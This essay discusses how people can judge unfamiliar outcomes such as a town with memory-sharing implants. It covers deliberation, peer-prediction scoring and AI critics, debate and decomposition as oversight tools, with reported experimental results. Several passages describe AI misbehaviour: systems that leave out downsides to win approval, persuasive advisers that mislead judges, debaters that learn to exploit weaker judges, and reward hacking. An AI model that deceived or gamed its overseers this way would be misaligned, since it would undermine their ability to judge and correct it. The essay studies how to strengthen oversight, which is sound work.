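The machine chooses a statement because it predicts that the group will approve of it, which is a concern when the group is judging unfamiliar outcomes. If all the members overlook how shared memories affect mourning, a statement that raises the subject may well lose to one that doesn't. The group would then agree more easily, partly because the statement leaves out the hardest question. The research appeared in *Science* with "common ground" in its title, and finding common ground is a different task from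 finding out whether the group is right.

Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation, little research had tested whether language models improve deliberation.

Later systems give AI a larger role. In *Habermolt*, which shares an author with the Habermas Machine, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) propose having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, because even mediated discussion takes a lot of each person's time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested a similar idea with 746 people. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred having their own agent to giving their views to a single AI model. Agents closed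 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. For example, if satisfaction were 4 out of 7 with the single model and 5 with direct participation, it would be 4.68 with agents.

In separate tests, agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence, but neither trait is a good reason for a view to prevail. Delegation also deprives evaluators of much of the benefit of deliberation, because an agent can spend an hour discussing the town without the evaluator having thought about it.

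Developers also cannot assume that a simulated discussion will match a real one. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reran the Korean poll with agents built from the records of real respondents. In one version, support for resuming construction fell from 69.5% to 45.0% over three rounds of debate, while the real panel's support rose slightly. Support ended at 47.6% among agents that received no replies from one another, so most of the change did not depend on debate.

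### Whether deliberation improves opinions

One objection to discussion is that it makes groups more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups in two Colorado cities to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. After talking mainly to people who already agreed with them, participants in liberal Boulder became more liberal and those in conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Evaluators who all enjoy company might similarly raise one another's ratings from 5 to 7.

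Deliberative polls try to prevent polarisation with balanced materials, moderators and mixed groups. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes polls on Stanford's platform that assign people to discussion rooms at random. The Stanford lab's *America in One Room* reports that supporters of opposing parties moved closer together on many contested issues in three national experiments. This is good evidence that discussion doesn't have to polarise people, although it comes from the organisers. Random assignment produces mixed groups only if the pool is mixed, which may not be the case for a developer that hires all its raters from one city.

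Discussion also makes evaluators' errors less independent. If six evaluators each make errors with variance σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + 5ρ)/6. With independent errors, the variance is 0.17σ². If discussion raises the correlation to 0.5, the variance is 0.58σ², about the same as for 1.7 independent evaluators. Discussion can still be worthwhile if it makes each evaluator's errors smaller. A developer should record private ratings before the discussion so that the original disagreement isn't lost.

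Briefing material can steer everybody in the same direction. In a controlled deliberative poll by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific cases. They may have learned that their fears were exaggerated, or the cases may have been unusually favourable. To reduce this risk, organisers usually have outsiders vet the material, as civil-society groups and academics did for the November 2025 poll. Vetting should catch a slanted argument more reliably than the omission of a consequence that no expert has considered.

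For the town, two teams who never see each other's work could each write a briefing, and the developer could randomly assign each evaluator to read one. The AI system that proposed the implants should write neither. If the two groups' average ratings differed by a point, the evaluators' conclusions would depend heavily on who wrote the briefing. Even if the ratings were similar, both teams could still have missed the same thing.

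The most basic difficulty is that evaluators' opinions can change without improving. Discussion can help a great deal when questions have checkable answers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. This supports having evaluators discuss how many residents would leave the town, but it is weaker evidence that discussion would help them judge how much those departures should matter.

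Some researchers use the results of deliberation as a standard for judging other influences on opinion. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment in which over 4,000 Americans discussed a topic from earlier deliberative polls with one of six AI models, while a control group discussed travel. The models tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The researchers find this reassuring, and it is some evidence that the models weren't pushing people toward peculiar views. But the models may present many of the same arguments as the polls' briefing booklets, so both could lead people to the same mistake.

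Deliberation has an advantage even when no one knows the correct answer, because participants can explain what changed their minds. Others can then tell whether someone changed a rating because of a newly noticed fact or to match the group.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Evaluators also need a reason to think carefully and answer honestly. Rainfall forecasters can be paid for accuracy because their forecasts can be checked against the weather. Judgments about outcomes that will never happen or are decades away can't be checked this way, but several methods use other people's answers as a substitute.

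In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, each forecaster tries to predict the median answer of a separate panel of skilled forecasters. Suppose two panels estimate what percentage of residents would have the implant removed within ten years. If a member of the first panel says 30% and the second panel's median is 25%, the member loses (30 − 25)² = 25 points. When the panels can't communicate, forecasters can usually best predict the other panel's answer by trying to estimate the truth. On questions that could later be checked, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the actual results.

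The surprisingly popular rule is meant for questions the majority may get wrong. It asks people a yes-or-no question and what share of others they expect to say yes, then picks whichever answer is more common than people predicted. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes, so "no" is more common than predicted and the rule picks it. In their experiments, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

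Suppose a developer asks evaluators whether most residents of the town would still want the implant after ten years, and 60% answer "yes". On average, they had predicted that 75% of evaluators would give that answer. The other 40% answered "no", which is more than the predicted 25%, so the rule selects "no".

A simple model shows why this can be sensible. Suppose that 85% of evaluators would say yes if most residents would still want the implant, and 60% would say yes if most wouldn't, because the pleasant answer comes to mind more easily. The evaluators all know these figures and start out 65% confident that most residents would still want it. By Bayes' rule, those who lean towards yes raise their confidence to about 72%, and those who lean towards no lower it to 41%. The first group then predicts that 78% of evaluators will say yes, and the second predicts 70%. If most residents wouldn't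 want the implant, the average prediction is 75% but only 60% say yes, so the rule picks no. If most would, the average prediction is 77% and 85% say yes, so the rule picks yes. The developer needs only the evaluators' answers and predictions to apply the rule, not the 85%, 60% or 65% figures.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) uses the same comparison to reward individuals. Part of each person's score is ln(x/y), where x is the share who gave that person's answer and y is the average predicted share. In this example, people who answered no score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and those who answered yes score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. (Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions, which makes almost no difference here.) The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of what others will say. Answering honestly improves a person's expected score because people who hold an opinion tend to expect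 it to be more common than others do, as in the 78% and 70% predictions. They can therefore expect their real opinion to be more common than the average prediction.

These methods suit factual questions better than questions of value. If the developer had asked whether people would personally like to live in the town, the same 60% and 75% could just mean that evaluators overestimate other people's taste for company. The 40% who said no might be right only about their own preferences.

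They also don't work when everyone overlooks the same thing. Suppose nobody thinks of waking up with a neighbour's grief, and 85% say yes whether or not this would eventually make residents want the implant removed. The answers then can't show which case is true, and any gap between the 85% and the prediction is noise. With reciprocal scoring, two panels could both forecast that 5% of residents would have the implant removed when the true figure would be 40%, and every member would get a perfect score. The methods can reduce errors that vary between people, but they can't detect the shared error b.

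Reciprocal scoring could penalise the only evaluator who notices a problem. If she expects the other panel to miss it, she will score better by forecasting 5% than by giving her true estimate of 40%. The surprisingly popular rule wouldn't penalise her, but among 100 evaluators her answer changes the overall percentage by only one point, while chance alone typically moves it by three or four. The developer would do better to ask for her reason and show it to the other 99.

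## Giving evaluators AI critics and debaters

If none of 100 evaluators considers that neighbours will wake to a bereaved family's grief the morning after a death, none of them can mention it to the others. An AI system might think of it, because it can work through far more consequences of a description than a person has time for. Researchers have proposed using such systems to criticise outcome descriptions, split the evaluator's question into easier ones, or debate the answer.

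### How the help is meant to work

A critic reads the description of the town with shared memories and lists what it omits. It might point out that the description doesn't specify whether residents can withhold a day, or that a survey of residents would miss anyone who had moved away. This can help because checking a point is usually easier than thinking of it. For example, an evaluator who hadn't thought of mourning can see at once that the description implies it when the critic brings it up.

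*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes a family of methods in which people use a critic's comments when they rate the main model, and supervise the critic in the same way. Because the critic is also trained on people's approval, it gets no reward for a comment that raters can't appreciate, even if that comment is the most important one.

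Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones. An evaluator could answer whether residents can refuse the implant, how many are likely to stop confiding in friends, and how much that would matter, instead of rating the town outright. People or AI systems can split each of these questions again. Once the questions are easy enough to answer reliably, someone combines the answers into a rating.

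In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI system argues for a high rating and another for a low one, and training rewards whichever persuades the judge. A system that describes the town unopposed gains by leaving out the mourning, but a debate gives its opponent a reason to mention it. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so that both systems do best by being honest. Debaters can also narrow a long argument to the one point it depends on, so the judge doesn't have to check the rest.

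### Comparing assisted non-experts with experts

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether such help works, but the help is meant for questions that people can't answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts work on it with the model's help but without consulting experts, and the experts then grade the results. If a method lets non-experts do well on the first attempt at many such tasks, it might also work where no experts exist.

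Bowman and colleagues ran a small trial of this idea. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Another answered questions about 5,000-word stories with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. When they could consult a chatbot, participants were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been without it. Each group's results come from four people, because the researchers excluded one who had done better unaided than the chatbot.

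Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. They suggest that some of the benefit came from the simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and copying the chatbot when you don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% right. If the chatbot is right 65% of the time on every topic, copying it when in doubt gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%. Together they score higher than either would alone, although the person hasn't judged whether anything the chatbot wrote was sound. This strategy wouldn't help with the town, because evaluators have no answers of their own.

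### Debate compared with a single adviser

Many experiments compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for a randomly assigned answer and so is right half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier experiments. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues reported that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In a similar set-up in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas stronger single advisers made them less accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer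 directly when there was no hidden text. Researchers have since used debate to train models. Kenton's group reported in 2026 that this reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what was intended, but another group found that the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker model judging them.

Judges may also hold strong beliefs before a debate begins. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge answered true or false, went through three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and answered again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

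| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues' headline figure of 15.2% for mainstream judges is the gap between the judges' final accuracy after a debate and after a single adviser. About half of that gap arose because the adviser made the judges less accurate. The corresponding gap for sceptics, 4.7 points, was not statistically significant.

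The single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when it argued for the truth, and judges who started out right abandoned their answer 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Judges were also badly overconfident after hearing it. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's confidence and whether they were right, was 0.335 after the single adviser and 0.231 after debates. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An evaluator who reads only the description written by the system that proposed the implants is in much the same position as the judges who heard one adviser.

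### When people know the system is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a harsh comparison, because anyone who defers to it does badly. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which people knew that the AI system was usually but not always right.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they answered alone, discussed the question with a chatbot and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot got three of the four right when asked directly. Before the conversation, half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

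| | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 55 |
| Participants with the chatbot | 69 |
| Participants with the chatbot and arguments for both answers | 73 |
| Chatbot alone | 75 |

The difference between 69% and 73% was not significant, and both groups would have done at least as well by copying the chatbot. But when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, people who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate than those who hadn't. This comparison matters because an overseer's job is to catch the rare wrong answers. The researchers had not planned it, however, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

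Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together information from several questions. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation. A system that consistently defended its wrong answer would not give evaluators either of these ways to find the right one.

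The second study gave people more time and something closer to a critic. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they read a model's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received six AI-written suggestions about what to check. Experts confirmed that whenever the model's answer was wrong, at least one suggestion seemed likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. But people with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching, even when those answers were wrong.

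So a helpful criticism can fail to change the evaluator's verdict. An evaluator who has approved twenty sound programmes from the same system might read a critic's comment about mourning, spend a few minutes looking for reassurance, and approve the town as well.

### Debates about little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement about each. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants picked the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and picked again.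 Each person judged only one debate.

The researchers divided 507 people among five set-ups. They also used the answers of people who had read debates to calculate how well groups would have done by voting.

| Set-up | Correct before (%) | Correct after debate or advice (%) | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 | No |
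| Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 | No |
| Debate, ahead of a discussion with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 | No |
| Debate, ahead of a discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | No |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1 | 62.5 | Yes |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8 | 65.3 | Yes |

The main result is less impressive than a 16-point gain suggests, because judges in the debate group started well below 50%. Replacing all their answers with coin tosses would have produced more than half of the gain. They finished 9 points ahead of the people who heard a single adviser, but the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance. However, Rahman and colleagues found a 10-point gap in several hundred sessions, and the two experiments together are fairly good evidence that debate beats a single adviser on questions of fact.

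Voting did best. It can raise accuracy because, if three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65% of the time. It can also lower accuracy when judges share a mistake. If each is right 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a majority that is right only 35% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence helped a little more, since confident judges were more often right. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the answers. Discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups of people and from 54.3% to 57.1% for people who talked to two AI models.

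A developer can't hold a debate about each of 10,000 programmes, so it would be useful if one debate improved people's answers to related questions. Carro and colleagues think it does, because people who answered a related question were about as accurate as people who answered the debated question. But the true difference between the groups could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, and accuracy on the related questions was not significantly better than chance.

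Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When three copies of one model deliberated, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, and the only judge with the wrong answer did so 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges, which reached 78.5% accuracy when told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. All these models are now out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to how current ones would judge.

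### What a debate about the town could settle

The statements in these experiments were true or false, and the researchers knew which. A rating of the town depends partly on such claims and partly on how good or bad the facts are. Suppose one AI system argues that the town deserves a 6 and another that it deserves a 2. They might dispute the following claims.

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
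| Neighbours will remember a bereaved family's grief | The description itself |
| Residents can withhold a day | The implant's specifications |
| The survey included people who had moved away | The survey's records |
| The implant caused the fall in loneliness | Comparison with similar towns, at least in part |
| Friends will stop confiding in one another | Evidence from close-knit villages, but only weakly |
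| The loss of privacy outweighs the fall in loneliness | Nothing outside the evaluator's own values |

Debate should work well for the first three claims. If one debater claims that residents can withhold a day, the other can quote the specifications. Debate could also improve forecasts about causes and friendship by bringing out evidence on both sides. If the town is still a proposal, there are no survey records, and several of these claims become forecasts too.

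Suppose the debaters agree on all the facts, but one still thinks companionship is worth the loss of privacy and the other does not. Neither has made an error for its opponent to expose, so the mechanism that is supposed to favour honesty no longer works. The reward still goes to whichever side persuades the judge, so each has reason to use whatever the judge responds to, such as a tearful quarrel that the whole street remembers or a widow who is never alone. The systems' own leanings may also matter. The title of an earlier 2025 paper by Carro and colleagues reports that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue in line with their own beliefs.

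Debaters could still help with the valuation by comparing it with the evaluator's other judgments. If an evaluator rated a village where everybody knows everybody's business a 5 and now wants to give the town a 2 because of gossip, a debater can ask why the two ratings differ. The evaluator might reply that villagers choose what to tell, which is a good reason, or might realise that they were judging the town by a film. A third person can check whether the ratings conflict, so this kind of argument is harder to fake than an appeal to feeling. Such arguments make an evaluator more consistent, but not necessarily right.

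### Judgments that remain after splitting the question

Decomposition has a similar limit. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses plans to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Some of that work has no clear standard of success, and people's judgments of it are systematically flawed. The usual oversight methods assume that a person can answer each part of a split task clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some parts will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. One example is how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to the safety of a different, more capable one.

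The town example has subquestions like this. An evaluator could split "How bad is it that nobody can keep a day private?" into the loss of protection from ridicule, the strain on friendships and the loss of a part of life nobody else sees. The evaluator would still have to judge how much each of these matters, and no further splitting turns that into a question of fact.

Bowkis and colleagues themselves reply that splitting a task is still useful if people can judge each part better than the whole. That seems achievable for the town. "How bad would it be if your neighbours knew about every argument you had at home?" is easier to answer than "How good is this town from 1 to 7?", because many evaluators have lived in a flat with thin walls. Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the parts are easier to judge in AI safety research.

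Even if each part is easier to judge, the overall judgment may not improve, because somebody has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a system is safe. If all ten rely on one doubtful assumption, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would. Splitting a rating can fail in the same way. Suppose an evaluator's overall rating of an outcome is typically off by 2 points, but they could instead add up ten separate contributions, each typically off by half a point. If the ten errors are independent, the total is typically off by √10 × 0.5, or about 1.6 points, which is an improvement. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 2.5 + 22.5ρ, which exceeds the original variance of 4 once ρ is above about 0.07. With a correlation of 0.5, the total is typically off by 3.7 points,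 nearly twice as much as the unaided rating.

Evaluators' errors about the town could easily be correlated. Someone who pictures only the first morning will exaggerate the embarrassment, the strain on friendships and the wish to leave. Having one AI system write all ten questions could also produce correlated errors. The contributions may not simply add up either, as with exposure and company. An evaluator could therefore use the parts to find what they had missed, and then rate the town as a whole.

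### Whether models can make the remaining judgments

AI models might make these judgments instead of people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a different kind of judgment, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so *TASTE* used the preferences of experienced human researchers as the standard. Four people scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

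Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% for preferences that people still held with strong confidence. Some disagreements arose only because one person had misread a proposal, and discussion should correct those. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

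The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others scored within the range that guessing would often produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little. Low agreement also doesn't prove a model has worse judgment, since the researchers could be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

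Models seem to do better when results can be measured. *TasteVal* (2026) had models and human experts design AI experiments, and the same kind of coding agent ran both sets. The experts had first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject, but the best model still did better than the best human attempts. However, a model can be good at designing experiments without being good at predicting which will be worthwhile. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 experiments and rank them. Their first choices matched those of AI auditors more often than random picks would, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than always choosing the experiment a model had written first.

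Research proposals are very different from a town with implants, partly because they produce results that can eventually show who was right. No such result can show how much privacy is worth, so developers have even less basis for training a model to judge that or for checking whether it judges well. For now, they have more reason to use models to find considerations than to weigh them.

### Testing assistance on a valuation

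None of these experiments tests whether AI help improves people's judgments of how good an unfamiliar outcome is. Researchers could test part of this by adapting sandwiching to an outcome that some people have lived through and others haven't. Dialysis would be suitable because patients have already recorded their moods. Healthy people could predict those records unaided, with a critic's comments, after hearing a single adviser, or after a debate, and researchers could compare the accuracy of their predictions. A debate might improve the predictions by bringing up how patients adapt to treatment, or worsen them if one side described the needles vividly enough.

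The mood records wouldn't show how many years of full health are worth ten years on dialysis. To study that judgment, the researchers could adapt the two-briefing test by giving each participant one of two separate debates based on the same evidence. If the average answer was five years after one debate and seven after the other, people would be responding to how the debaters had argued. Using debaters from different developers would reduce the chance that both debates neglected the same consideration.
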